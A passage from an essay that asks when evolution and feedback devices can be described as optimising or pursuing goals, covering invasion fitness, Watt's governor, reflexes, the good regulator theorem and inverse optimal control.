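Without the phrase "under any constraint", every model would satisfy the definition. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that one could work out where evolution ends up in any model and then choose a function that peaks at those points. That function would be uninformative, much like the utility function that gives 1 to whatever a brick does.

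The condition can hold even if population size never settles down. In one standard model, which can produce chaotic fluctuations, next year's population is a·fᵇ times this year's, where f falls from 1 towards 0 as crowding increases. A rare type's long-run growth rate is ln a + bL, where L is the average of ln f over time, so evolution maximises (ln a)/b. Gyllenberg and colleagues find that if types with a higher a also have a higher b, evolution generally moves the population from chaotic fluctuations to a stable size.

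Textbooks usually say that evolution maximises either R₀ or the growth rate r. Each claim is correct in special circumstances. Evolution maximises r if the only effect of crowding is to add the same death rate for every individual. It maximises R₀ if crowding affects only the young and the evolving trait matters only later in life.

### A second resource

Now suppose there are two nutrients, at levels R₁ and R₂. Type A grows at the rate 3R₁ + R₂ − 1 and type B at R₁ + 3R₂ − 1. Each nutrient would stay at 0.8 if nothing ate it. A population of size N lowers a nutrient's level to 0.8/(1 + aN), where a is that nutrient's coefficient in the population's growth rate.

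If A lives alone, its population settles at N = 1, with R₁ = 0.8/4 = 0.2 and R₂ = 0.8/2 = 0.4. A's growth rate is then zero, but B's is 0.2 + 1.2 − 1 = 0.4, so B can invade. If B lives alone, the two resource levels are swapped and A can invade. No function ψ can fit this, since it would have to rank B above A and A above B. Each type leaves plenty of what the other needs, so neither environment is simply better than the other.

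Two types can also each prevent the other from invading. Suppose A grows at 2R₁ + R₂ − 1 but uses up mostly the second nutrient, perhaps by spoiling it, while B grows at R₁ + 2R₂ − 1 but uses up mostly the first. If A alone holds R₁ at 0.4 and R₂ at 0.2, its growth rate is zero and B's is 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so B cannot invade. B can exclude A in the same way, so whichever type arrives first stays.

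Evolution can still follow a single ranking of traits when there are two nutrients. If types differed only in their death rates, the type with the lowest death rate would win in every environment. If each type gained as much from one nutrient as from the other, only the sum R₁ + R₂ would matter, and a single number would again describe the environment.

Diseases are a more practical example. Epidemiologists long assumed that a disease evolves to maximise its R₀, which here means the number of hosts that the first case infects in a healthy population. Gyllenberg and colleagues examined this assumption in four models. In the simplest, an infected host infects others at the rate βS, where S is the density of healthy hosts, and dies at the rate α + d, where d is the death rate without the disease and α is the extra death rate due to it. This model matches the nutrient example, with healthy hosts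 as the resource, and R₀ ranks the strains correctly.

In the second model, healthy hosts also attack others, which adds κS to every host's death rate. Evolution now minimises (α + d)/(β − κ), so the trait with the highest R₀ may not win. Suppose κ = 1, d = 1 and the healthy population is 2 when there is no disease.

| Strain | β | α | R₀ | Healthy hosts once established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 3 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.0 |
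| Deadlier | 5 | 3.4 | 1.56 | 1.1 |

The deadlier strain has the higher R₀, but the milder one replaces it, because it can persist with fewer healthy hosts.

The other two models have no optimisation principle. In one, aggression increases with density, so adding healthy hosts helps the disease at first but eventually harms it, because healthy hosts kill infected ones too quickly. In the other, infected hosts also start fights, so a strain's growth depends separately on the numbers of healthy and infected hosts.

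### Who can invade whom

Gyllenberg and colleagues also state the condition without mentioning the environment. In this version, Y ranks at least as high as X if a rare Y does not decline among X residents. An optimisation principle requires this relation to be a global ordering. Ties must also be mutual, so if Y neither grows nor declines among X residents, X must neither grow nor decline among Y residents. These requirements are sufficient if the traits and invasion fitness meet mild continuity conditions.

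This is the same problem as representing preferences by a utility function, with "can invade" in place of "prefers". The continuity conditions rule out rankings like the airline's, which no utility function could represent, just as Debreu's condition did for infinitely many outcomes.

If there is no optimisation principle, there must be mutual exclusion, a rock-paper-scissors cycle, or both. In mutual exclusion, neither of two types can invade the other, as with the two types that spoil each other's food, so the ordering is incomplete. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, Y can invade X, Z can invade Y, and X can invade Z, so the ordering is not transitive. Two types that can each invade the other count as a degenerate cycle, because every type ties with itself: A ties with A, B invades A, and A invades B.

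If the trait is a single number, such as body size, biologists can look for both obstructions in a pairwise invasibility plot. The horizontal axis shows the resident's trait and the vertical axis shows the mutant's. A point is grey if the mutant can invade, white if it can't, and black if its growth rate is zero. The diagonal is always black, because a mutant there has the same trait as the resident.

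Suppose sizes run from 0 to 10 and the size closer to 5 always wins. In the plot, the column above a resident of size 3 is grey between 3 and 7 and white elsewhere. The column above a resident of size 7 is the same, because 3 and 7 are equally good.

This plot passes two tests. First, folding it along the diagonal always puts grey on white. White on white would mean that neither of two types can invade the other, and grey on grey would mean that each can invade the other. Second, whenever two traits tie, the columns above them have the same pattern. Gyllenberg and colleagues prove that if invasion fitness is continuous and the trait can take any value in an interval, a plot that passes both tests has an optimisation principle. A plot that contains a three-way cycle may pass the first test but must fail the second.

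Another warning sign is a rectangle, with sides parallel to the axes, that has two opposite corners in grey and the other two in white. Each of the two residents then keeps out a mutant that the other lets in. This can't happen under a single ranking, because any mutant that can invade a higher-ranked resident can also invade a lower-ranked one. If organisms have several evolving traits, Metz and colleagues suggest drawing plots for a sample of curves through the space of possible traits. A plot that shows any of these signs rules out a single ranking.

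### Cycles in nature

*An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) reproduces a 1996 paper in which Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported a cycle in a wild population of side-blotched lizards. The lizards lived on a sandstone outcrop 250 metres long in California. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are very aggressive and defend large territories, blue males defend smaller ones, and yellow males have no territory but sneak into those of other males. Blue was the most common colour in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

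Sinervo and Lively estimated each male's success from the number of females whose home ranges overlapped only his, plus his share of the females whose ranges overlapped several males'. They then calculated how a male's success varied with the colour of his neighbours.

| Winner and loser | Change for the winner | Change for the loser |
|---|---|---|
| Orange and blue | 1.10 more females of his own per blue neighbour (1993) | 0.11 fewer of his own per orange neighbour (1992) |
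| Yellow and orange | 0.23 more of his own and 0.54 more shared per orange neighbour (1992) | 0.55 fewer shared per yellow neighbour (1995) |
| Blue and yellow | 0.25 more shared per yellow neighbour | not given |

The year-to-year changes in colour covered only one cycle, which could have had other causes. The effects of neighbours are better evidence, because they show why each colour should lose ground to the next. Some of these effects were estimated from few cases. In 1993 orange males had an average of only 0.09 blue neighbours, so the figure of 1.10 is probably not very precise. A news story from UC Santa Cruz reports that Sinervo later found the same game in a second lizard species, with white males in place of blue ones.

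The genetics differ from what Sinervo and Lively assumed. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* that orange and blue males carry different versions of DNA near a single gene, but they found no genetic difference between blue and yellow males. According to The New York Times (2026), Corl speculates that males with the genetic background shared by blue and yellow males turn blue only if they gain territory.

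The three strategies can still form a cycle, but two inherited versions can't form a three-way cycle. If each version spreads when it is rare, as the simulations by Corl and colleagues suggest, the obstacle at the level of the genes is simpler, because each version can invade the other. Either a cycle or mutual invasion rules out a single ranking.

Benjamin Kerr and colleagues published a laboratory example in 2002, using three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One strain makes a toxin, one is sensitive to it and one is resistant. The toxin kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin-maker, because the toxin-maker is also resistant and making toxin slows its growth further.

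On undisturbed plates, where cells interact mostly with their neighbours, all three strains survived. In well-mixed flasks, the toxin-makers always eliminated the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then replaced the toxin-makers. A function that is highest for resistance would match this result, but it isn't an optimisation principle, because it would wrongly predict that the resistant strain also wins in a flask containing only sensitive and resistant cells.

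### How special are the conditions?

Metz and colleagues call an optimisation principle "a rather special property" and suspect that such principles appear often in published models because of how people build models. Gyllenberg and colleagues likewise attribute this to a preference for simplifications that make the mathematics easier. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) cite several works as showing that evolution rarely optimises, from populations to whole ecosystems.

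These are mostly judgements about possible models, not counts of natural populations. A condition that is rare among models could still hold approximately in many places, for example where microbes are short of one nutrient. But most organisms affect their food, their predators and their diseases in separate ways, so a single number probably seldom captures everything that matters about their environment. Diversity is also evidence against a single ranking, under which a successful invader always replaces the resident, so types can coexist only if they tie. Where several types persist and each recovers when it becomes rare, more than one feature of the environment must matter.

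Both theorems also assume that organisms breed true, or at least that genetics does not permanently prevent the best types from taking over. Sexual reproduction can violate this assumption, as it does in the population whose best genotype carries two different alleles. Even so, the theorems are the kind of conditional result that Birch recommends looking for.

Optimality models work fairly well even though the conditions for a single ranking are so special. Biologists who use these models choose a stand-in for fitness, such as the rate at which an animal gains energy, and calculate which behaviour maximises it. They have often justified this with little more than a reference to Fisher's theorem. Gyllenberg and colleagues give a better reason, which is that the resident at an evolutionary end point has the highest invasion fitness in the environment it creates. Someone who measures that environment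 can treat it as fixed and find the resident's traits by maximising fitness within it, whether or not there is a single ranking.

For example, suppose types in the two-nutrient model can have any gains a₁ and a₂ for which a₁² + a₂² = 8. These types have no single ranking, because a specialist on either nutrient can invade a population of specialists on the other. But a biologist who measures both nutrients at 0.25 can calculate that a type grows at a rate of 0.25(a₁ + a₂) − 1, which is highest when a₁ = a₂ = 2. She will correctly predict that the population consists of generalists.

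She could not use the same calculation to predict what would happen if a farm upstream doubled the supply of one nutrient. The microbes would change both levels as they evolved, so the figures of 0.25 would no longer apply. Gyllenberg and colleagues warn that optimality models are therefore of little use for predicting how a species will evolve under new fishing rules or in a warmer climate.

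## Do governors and reflexes pursue goals?

Microbes that live on a single nutrient hold it near a fixed level because they multiply when it rises and die off when it falls. This is negative feedback, in which a deviation causes a change that reduces the deviation. A thermostat also works by negative feedback, and people readily say that it tries to keep a room at 20 °C, though nobody supposes that the microbes are aiming at a nutrient level.

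### The centrifugal governor

A steam engine that drives several looms slows down when someone connects another loom and speeds up when the steam pressure rises. James Watt's governor reduces both effects. It has four main parts:

1. A vertical spindle, which the engine turns at a rate proportional to its own speed.
2. Two heavy balls on hinged arms, which swing outward and upward as the spindle turns faster.
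3. A sleeve, which slides up the spindle as the arms rise.
4. A linkage from the sleeve to the throttle valve in the steam pipe, which closes the valve as the sleeve rises.

At a steady speed, the arms settle at the angle given by cos θ = g/(lω²), where θ is their angle from the vertical, l is their length, ω is the speed of the spindle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms 30 cm long hang straight down until the spindle reaches about 55 turns a minute. They settle at 34° at 60 turns a minute and at 53° at 70.

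When someone connects another loom, the engine slows, the balls drop, the valve opens and more steam comes in. The engine then recovers most, but not all, of its speed. At the old speed, the arms would be at their old angle and the valve at its old opening, which lets in too little steam for the extra loom.

### The error that remains

A simple equation shows how large the remaining error is. Let x be the difference between the engine's speed and the desired speed, and suppose that

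x′ = −x − kx + d.

Here d is a constant disturbance, such as extra steam pressure, −x is resistance that grows with speed, and −kx is the governor's correction. At a steady speed x′ = 0, so x = d/(1 + k). If d = 10, the error is 10 without feedback (k = 0), 1 with k = 9 and 0.1 with k = 99. The error never reaches zero, because the correction is proportional to it and would disappear along with it.

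Engineers call this proportional control. Integral control removes the remaining error by adding a part that accumulates past errors:

x′ = −x − kx − z + d, z′ = cx, with c > 0.

As long as x is positive, z keeps growing and pushes the speed down harder. The system can settle only when x = 0, where z equals 10 and exactly cancels the disturbance. z can build up only if the speed deviates for a while, so integral control removes the lasting error but not the temporary one.

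The physicist James Clerk Maxwell made the same distinction in *On Governors* (1868). He called a regulator a "moderator" if it resists the machine in proportion to its excess speed, and kept the word "governor" for one that restores the normal speed. He counted Watt's governor as a moderator. If a moderator has strength F, the driving power is P, the resistance is R and the normal speed is V, the machine settles at V + (P − R)/F, so any lasting increase in driving power makes it run permanently faster.

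One of his true governors was the work of the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, who used it in electrical experiments. A rotating piece rubs against a loose wheel and tends to turn it one way, while a hanging weight pulls it the other way. When the machine runs too fast, the friction is stronger than the weight's pull, and the wheel gradually tightens a brake until the speed is no longer too high. When the machine runs too slowly, the weight pulls harder than the friction and the brake loosens. The wheel can rest only at the one speed where the two forces balance, and a heavier weight raises that speed.

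The drawback is that such a governor can overshoot. Maxwell derived the condition for the oscillations to die out,

(F/M + Y/B)(Y/B) > G/B,

where M and B are the inertia of the machine and of the wheel, Y is the viscous drag on the wheel and G is the strength of the brake. If M, B, F and Y all equal 1, G must be less than 2. Without any drag, no brake is weak enough. Jenkin's governor therefore had its weight hanging in a thick liquid. When its regulating power was turned up, it corrected the speed faster and faster, until at last the governor began to "dance" and the main shaft jerked.

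### Does Watt's governor have a set point?

Naftali Weinberger (2025) argues in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that Watt's governor cannot hold an exact set point. The angle of the arms depends on the engine's speed and also sets the valve opening, so the governor can let in a different amount of steam only at a different speed. Weinberger shows that the "desired speed" in textbook equations for the governor stands for whatever speed the engine settles at under its current load.

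He concludes that people should think of the governor more as matching steam supply to demand than as fixing a speed. If someone forced the engine to run at one speed, the arms would stop moving and the valve would no longer respond to the load. He applies the same idea to the body. Blood pressure and temperature vary over the day with activity and sleep, so a doctor who treats every departure from a fixed value as a fault may misunderstand what the body is doing.

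Weinberger's claim about speed is correct, though Maxwell had already made it. Weinberger also writes that control systems that could hold a quantity constant did not arrive until the 1920s, which seems too late given Jenkin's governor. Matching steam to load doesn't distinguish Watt's device from an integral governor, which must also supply as much steam as the load requires but does so at a single speed.

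His more useful point is that an integral controller has a set point in a way that a proportional one does not. In Jenkin's governor, the weight fixes the speed. If an engineer changes the weight, the machine will hold a new speed, the same for every load within its range. Watt's governor has adjustable parts too, but no setting of them keeps the speed the same under all loads.

### Two kinds of reflex

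The reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove begins when heat strong enough to damage the skin activates nerve endings. Their signals travel to the spinal cord, where connecting nerve cells excite the muscles that bend the arm and inhibit those that straighten it. A stronger signal produces a stronger movement, and the muscles may keep contracting after the heat is gone. The heat triggers the withdrawal, which usually ends the pain, but nothing in the pathway compares the hand's position with a target position.

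The stretch reflex is a closed feedback loop. Sensors among a muscle's fibres, called muscle spindles, fire faster as the muscle lengthens. In the spinal cord, their nerves connect directly to the nerve cells that make the same muscle contract. If someone puts a bottle on a waiter's tray, his arm sinks and the muscle stretches. The spindles then fire faster and the muscle pulls harder, so the arm sinks less than it otherwise would. The extra pull depends on the extra stretch, as in Watt's governor, so the reflex alone can't return the tray to exactly its old height. The brain can also adjust the spindles through separate nerves, which lets the same loop hold the muscle near different lengths.

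A doctor's tap below the kneecap sets off the stretch reflex in the thigh. The tap stretches the muscle briefly, and the stretch is gone by the time the muscle contracts to correct it, so the leg kicks. Someone who saw only the kick might mistake the reflex for a triggered response.

One can tell the two kinds apart by "opening the loop", which means stopping the response from affecting the signal that causes it. Staddon, in *Direct Orientation and Feedback*, describes this experiment for animals that turn towards light, such as pill-bugs. In his model, the difference in light between the two eyes is x = A sin θ, where θ is the angle between the animal's heading and the light, and the animal turns at the rate

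dθ/dt = −Bx.

The animal keeps turning until both eyes receive equal light, at which point it faces the source. If an injury halves B, the animal turns more slowly but ends up facing the same way. Experimenters observed this when they immobilised or removed some of an animal's legs. But if they blind one eye and light the whole area evenly, turning no longer changes x, so the animal goes round in circles.

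Adding a constant to the equation makes the animal hold a fixed angle to the light, as ants do when they steer by the sun. With dθ/dt = −Bx − C, it settles where sin θ = −C/(AB). If C/(AB) is 0.5, the angle is 30° to one side of the light. The model contains no separate record of this angle. The angle depends on how strongly the animal turns as well as on C, so if an injury halved B and left C unchanged, it would increase from 30° to 90°.

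Staddon also describes maggots that crawl away from light by swinging their heads from side to side and comparing the brightness. If an experimenter turns on a second light whenever the maggot faces the darker end, the maggot will crawl towards the brighter end. Each turn reduces the light at that moment, but overall the maggot gets nearer to the light it normally avoids, and it has no long-term memory that would let it notice this.

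In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), the philosopher John Dewey argued that psychologists were wrong to treat stimulus and response as separate parts. His example was a child who reaches for a candle and burns her fingers. In the usual account, the light is a stimulus that makes her reach, and the burn is a second stimulus that makes her pull back. Dewey pointed out that the child was looking before she reached, that her head and eye movements affected what she saw, and that seeing continued to guide her hand. He saw the whole process as a circuit. What counts as the stimulus depends on what the person is doing, since a sudden noise means something different to someone reading than to someone hunting.

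This describes the waiter's arm well, because its muscle is always contracting to some extent and sensing its own length, so the loop has no natural first step. It is less convincing for the withdrawal reflex, where a physiologist can trace the signal from skin to spinal cord to muscle in a definite order, even if posture and attention affect how strong the movement is.

### Purpose as negative feedback

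In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that scientists could define purpose without mentioning minds. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. They argued that an object needs signals from the goal at some point to direct it there, so purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. They called behaviour controlled by such feedback "teleological". A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship is teleological in this sense. An ordinary clock is not purposeful, because its movement has no particular end.

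Their approach explained some things that talk of intentions did not. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, can't lift a glass of water to their lips without swinging it more and more wildly. Rosenblueth and his colleagues compared this to a machine with poorly damped feedback, which also made Jenkin's governor oscillate.

The philosopher Richard Taylor replied in 1950 that such a definition counts far too much as purposeful. The bathtub that Weinberger uses to introduce feedback illustrates the problem. Water flows in from the tap at a steady rate and drains faster as it gets deeper. If someone pours in an extra bucket, the depth rises, the outflow increases and the water returns to its old level. This is negative feedback with a definite final condition, but hardly anyone would say that the bath is trying to keep the water at that depth.

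Taylor also objected that people pursue things that don't exist. An alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone can't receive signals from it. One could answer that he compares each substance he makes with a description of the stone he has in mind, and that the mismatch is the signal. But this changes the definition to require an internal standard of comparison, which Jenkin's governor arguably has in its weight and the bath lacks.

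Rosenblueth and Wiener answered that the methods that work for machines are also the only fruitful ones for studying animals and people. Taylor replied that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some future state and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about. This requirement excludes the bath, but it leaves open how to tell whether something has beliefs and desires. Feedback control can be tested for, and it is useful to know which systems have it, but it is too common to be what people ordinarily mean by purpose.

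### Does the arm angle represent speed?

If having a goal requires something like a belief, it matters whether the governor contains anything that represents the engine. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) that it does not. He imagined a computational governor that repeatedly measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, and moves it. This device uses symbols that stand for the speed. Watt's governor does the same job without measurements, calculations or separate steps, and van Gelder suggested that thinking might work more like that.

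Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the speed, even though one can read the speed from it. He argued that a correlation isn't enough for representation, and that this one holds only when the engine is running steadily. If the spindle suddenly goes from 60 to 70 turns a minute, the arms start at 34° and take some time to reach 53°, the steady angle for the new speed. He also thought the idea of representation was too simple for the relationship, because the angle and the speed continuously affect each other.

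In 1998 the philosopher William Bechtel defended the view that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. The valve responds only to the arms, so their angle stands in for the speed in controlling the steam. Someone who asked why the governor has arms would need to know this to understand how it works. The arms take time to respond to changes in speed, but this delay is not a serious problem for Bechtel's view. A thermometer just carried in from the garden still represents temperature, even though its reading is wrong for the room.

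Bechtel seems right to me if a representation is anything that carries information about a quantity for another part to use. But in that sense the float in a toilet cistern represents the water level, so his conclusion doesn't tell us much about thinking. Nor does it show that Watt's governor represents a goal, because the angle of its arms represents the engine's actual speed and no part of it represents the speed the engine should have.

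### Must a good regulator contain a model?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that successful regulation requires a model. They concluded that the brain, so far as it regulates well for survival, must form models of its environment. The title became a slogan, but the theorem they proved is much weaker.

Suppose the weather outside a greenhouse is cold, mild or hot, and a regulator can heat it, leave it alone or open the windows. The weather S and the response R together determine the temperature inside, Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy

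H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

as small as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the temperature is, and it is zero if the temperature is always the same.

For each kind of weather, all the responses an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same temperature. Suppose it sometimes heated and sometimes opened the windows in cold weather, and this led to two different temperatures. It could then lower the entropy by choosing the response that gives the more common temperature slightly more often, but an optimal regulator has already minimised the entropy. One response to each kind of weather is therefore enough, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one. Its response is a function of the state of the system, and this function is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

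They acknowledge that other regulators may do equally well without being models in this sense, but call them unnecessarily complex. Their measure of success also ignores which outcome occurs, so a greenhouse that is always freezing scores as well as one that is always warm.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds two objections. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which leaves it nothing to reconstruct. A regulator that only copies its input to its output would also count as a model, however complicated the system was. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls the main theorem correct but trivial. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) notes that people still debate whether the original paper shows what its title claims.

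We also learn little about governors from the theorem. Conant and Ashby regard regulation that waits for an error as primitive, because it always leaves some variation. Their example of better regulation is a cow standing in a stream of ice-cold air. Its skin senses the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. The theorem also covers regulation by error, but even if Watt's governor were optimal, the theorem would show only that its response depended on the state of the engine, which is already clear from the linkage.

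Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He first lets the regulator see only data X from which it can work out S, and then allows S to remain uncertain given X. He also replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then responds the same way to any two values of X that imply the same probabilities for S. It therefore behaves the same as a regulator that calculates those probabilities and acts on them, though it may not calculate them itself.

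To show that a regulator must really contain a model, Wentworth has the information arrive in two rounds. Suppose a farmer reads several weather reports in the morning, writes a note and throws the reports away. In the afternoon he learns what he has to decide, and he has only the note to go on. If the only possible decision is whether to cover the hay, and this is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 30%, the note can be a single word. If there are many possible decisions, each with a different threshold, the note must record the chance of rain itself. Wentworth proves that the stored information must amount to the probabilities of the system's states under four conditions:

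1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
2. It must store early information until later information arrives.
3. It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The later information can pose enough different problems that any two different sets of probabilities call for different decisions in at least one of them.

The theorem does establish a result about models, but only under demanding conditions. Watt's governor has one task and responds to the speed as it changes, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model inside it. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the earlier version to cases where the regulator has imperfect knowledge and the outcome is partly random.

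Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, ask instead when an observer can interpret a regulator as having beliefs. They choose a set of good combinations of regulator state and environment state. The system is a good regulator if this set contains a non-empty subset that the system never leaves once inside. They interpret each regulator state as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that subset.

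Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C, and any temperature from 19 to 21 °C meets its goal. The system repeats a cycle of four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can say the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. If the heater is on and the next reading is 21, the thermostat switches it off, and its new belief, 20 or 21, fits the reading. Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has an interpretation of this kind, in which its beliefs change consistently and always imply that its goal is being met.

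The model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes, but it still satisfies the theorem. They conclude that engineers need not build a model before designing a regulator, contrary to what Conant and Ashby suggested. They also stress that the observer chooses the good set. Someone who wanted the room between 19 and 21 °C and someone who only wanted it above freezing could both call the same thermostat a good regulator, but they would attribute different goals to it.

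## Can a governor be described as minimising a cost?

Control engineers ask whether there is a cost that a regulator minimises, which is a harder question than whether a thermostat meets a chosen goal. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer starts with a cost and calculates the control rule that minimises it. The inverse problem is to start with the rule and look for a cost that it minimises.

Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, illustrates the ordinary problem with a room that should stay at 20 °C while people open doors and the weather changes. The cost might be the time the room takes to return to 20 °C after each disturbance. Yokoyama hoped solving the inverse problem would separate rules that are optimal in some sense from those that are not. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, had already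 solved some simple cases of it, and Rudolf Kalman published the first general result in 1964.

The inverse problem also has a practical use. According to *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024), the ordinary problem is essentially unsolvable for nonlinear machines with more than a few variables. Engineers can instead construct a rule that works and then prove that it minimises some sensible cost.

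### A worked example

Let x be the deviation of an engine's speed from normal, and u the controller's correction:

x′ = ax + u, with u = −kx.

If a is negative, a deviation dies out by itself, and if a is positive, it grows unless the controller acts. Suppose the cost is the total of qx² + ru² over all future time, where q weights the deviation x and r > 0 weights the effort u.

To find the best rule, suppose that the lowest possible cost from x onwards is px². At each moment, the cost being paid plus the rate of change of px² must be zero for the best u and no less than zero for any other:

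qx² + ru² + 2px(ax + u) ≥ 0.

The left side is smallest when u = −(p/r)x, so k = p/r. Setting that smallest value to zero gives

q/r = k² − 2ak.

Every k that stabilises the engine therefore corresponds to exactly one ratio of weights. When a = 1, any k above 1 stabilises it. The table gives the totals for an engine that starts at x = 1.

| k | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort | Fitted q/r |
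|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 8 |

The rule with k = 1.5 minimises only a cost that rewards deviation. It corrects so weakly that the deviation lasts a long time, and it ends up with more deviation and more effort than the rule with k = 2, so it cannot minimise a cost that penalises both. The rule with k = 2 minimises effort alone, provided that the controller has to bring the deviation to zero (otherwise doing nothing would take the least effort). Above k = 2, extra effort reduces the deviation, so each choice of k minimises some cost that penalises both.

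If a is negative, k² − 2ak is positive for every positive k. The simple proportional governor x′ = −x − kx + d has a = −1, so k = 9 corresponds to a ratio of 99 and k = 99 to a ratio of 9,999. These costs describe recovery from a single push, because a lasting disturbance d would leave a lasting error and make the total cost infinite. In this sense, the simple governor minimises a cost whatever positive value k has, so minimising a cost is not evidence of good design.

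### Kalman's test

Kalman's result covers systems with many variables and one control input. It uses the return difference, which an engineer can find by cutting the feedback loop at the throttle. She sends in a steady oscillation of size 1 and frequency ω, and it comes back as −L(iω). The return difference is what she sent minus what came back, or 1 + L(iω). At frequencies where its size is below 1, feedback amplifies disturbances.

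Suppose that the input can influence every variable, and that the cost is quadratic and never rewards deviation. Kalman proved that a stable rule is optimal for some such cost exactly when

|1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω.

For the engine above, L(iω) = k/(iω − a), so

|1 + L(iω)|² = 1 + (k² − 2ak)/(ω² + a²).

With a = 1, the size of the return difference at very low frequencies is 0.5 for k = 1.5 and 2 for k = 3, so the test agrees with the formula for q/r.

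The engineer Roger Brockett shows in *Optimal Linear Systems* that a rule which passes still keeps the system stable if the strength of the correction varies over time, as long as the strength never falls below half its design value. Halving k = 3 leaves 1.5, which still stabilises the engine, but halving k = 1.5 leaves 0.75, which does not. An engineer can weaken a controller to check a claim that it minimises a quadratic cost.

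Watt's governor fails the test once its arms enter the equations. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give the standard equations for small deviations. With convenient constants, they are

v′ = u, h″ = −2h − 2h′ + v, u = −h,

where v is the excess speed and h is how far the arms are above their steady angle. This governor is stable. But at ω = 1 its return difference is 0.63 in size, so feedback makes a disturbance at that frequency 58% larger. Other constants don't help. The arms need friction for the governor to be stable, and with friction the return difference always drops below 1 at high enough frequencies.

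When the engine has just sped up and the governor's arms have not yet moved, an optimal rule would already reduce the steam, because the excess speed is sure to add to the cost. Watt's governor reduces the steam only once the arms rise.

Controllers with several inputs can fail in another way. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) restates a condition that Antony Jameson and Eliezer Kreindler published in 1973. Among other things, it requires the matrix KB to be symmetric, where K gives each input's response to each variable and B gives each input's effect on each variable. Suppose two inputs push x and y directly, with u₁ = −ax − cy and u₂ = cx − ay. This produces the spiral discussed earlier, and KB is symmetric only if c = 0. If the cost weights both inputs equally, an optimal controller pushes in the direction that reduces the remaining cost fastest, so it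 can't spiral.

### Admitting more costs

A rule that fits no ordinary quadratic cost may still fit another kind, but changing only the penalty on deviation doesn't help. Yokoyama showed that if effort is squared and the penalty is a non-negative polynomial, a linear rule can be optimal only if the penalty is quadratic too.

In *Optimal Linear Systems*, Brockett changes the effort term as well, from u² to u⁴, u⁶ and so on. The rule with k = 1.5 then minimises 1.69x⁴ + u⁴. Fourth powers make one big push add much more to the cost than several small ones, which favours a gentle controller. As the power goes up, the lowest k that can be optimal falls from 2 towards 1, so every k that stabilises the engine is optimal for some cost with a high enough power. Brockett found that most costs of this kind have nonlinear optimal rules.

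His own example amounts to a trolley on a frictionless track, which a controller returns to a set position by controlling its acceleration (y″ = u). If the trolley starts at rest and overshoots by more than about 4%, the controller's rule does not minimise any ordinary quadratic cost. If the cost uses higher powers, the overshoot limit rises towards 16%.

The most permissive class of costs allows products of deviation and effort. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that every linear system whose feedback has no memory minimises a quadratic cost of this kind. For example, the rule with k = 1.5 minimises x²/4 + (x + u)². This cost is fairly natural because x + u is the rate at which x changes when a = 1, so it penalises both deviation and rapid change, as the designer of a passenger lift might want.

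But the same class also contains (u + kx)², which is zero whenever the controller follows its rule. A controller with any k minimises a cost of this form, even with k = 0.5, which lets the engine run away. Like the utility function that gives 1 to whatever a system does, this cost only restates the behaviour. Kreindler and Jameson find that if the cost may also include the rate at which u changes, every sufficiently smooth linear controller with a finite memory minimises some cost. This includes integral controllers, which add up past errors.

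| Costs admitted | Engine with a = 1, k = 1.5 | Watt's governor |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, with no reward for deviation | No | No |
| Higher even powers | Yes | No |
| Squares plus products of deviation and effort | Yes | Yes |

Even within a narrow class of costs, the same rule can minimise more than one. If the trolley's rule is u = −y − 2v, where v = y′ is its velocity, it minimises both the total of y² + 2v² + u² and the total of (y + v)² + v² + u². The two costs differ by 2yv, the rate of change of y², so over the whole journey their totals differ by an amount that depends only on where the trolley starts.

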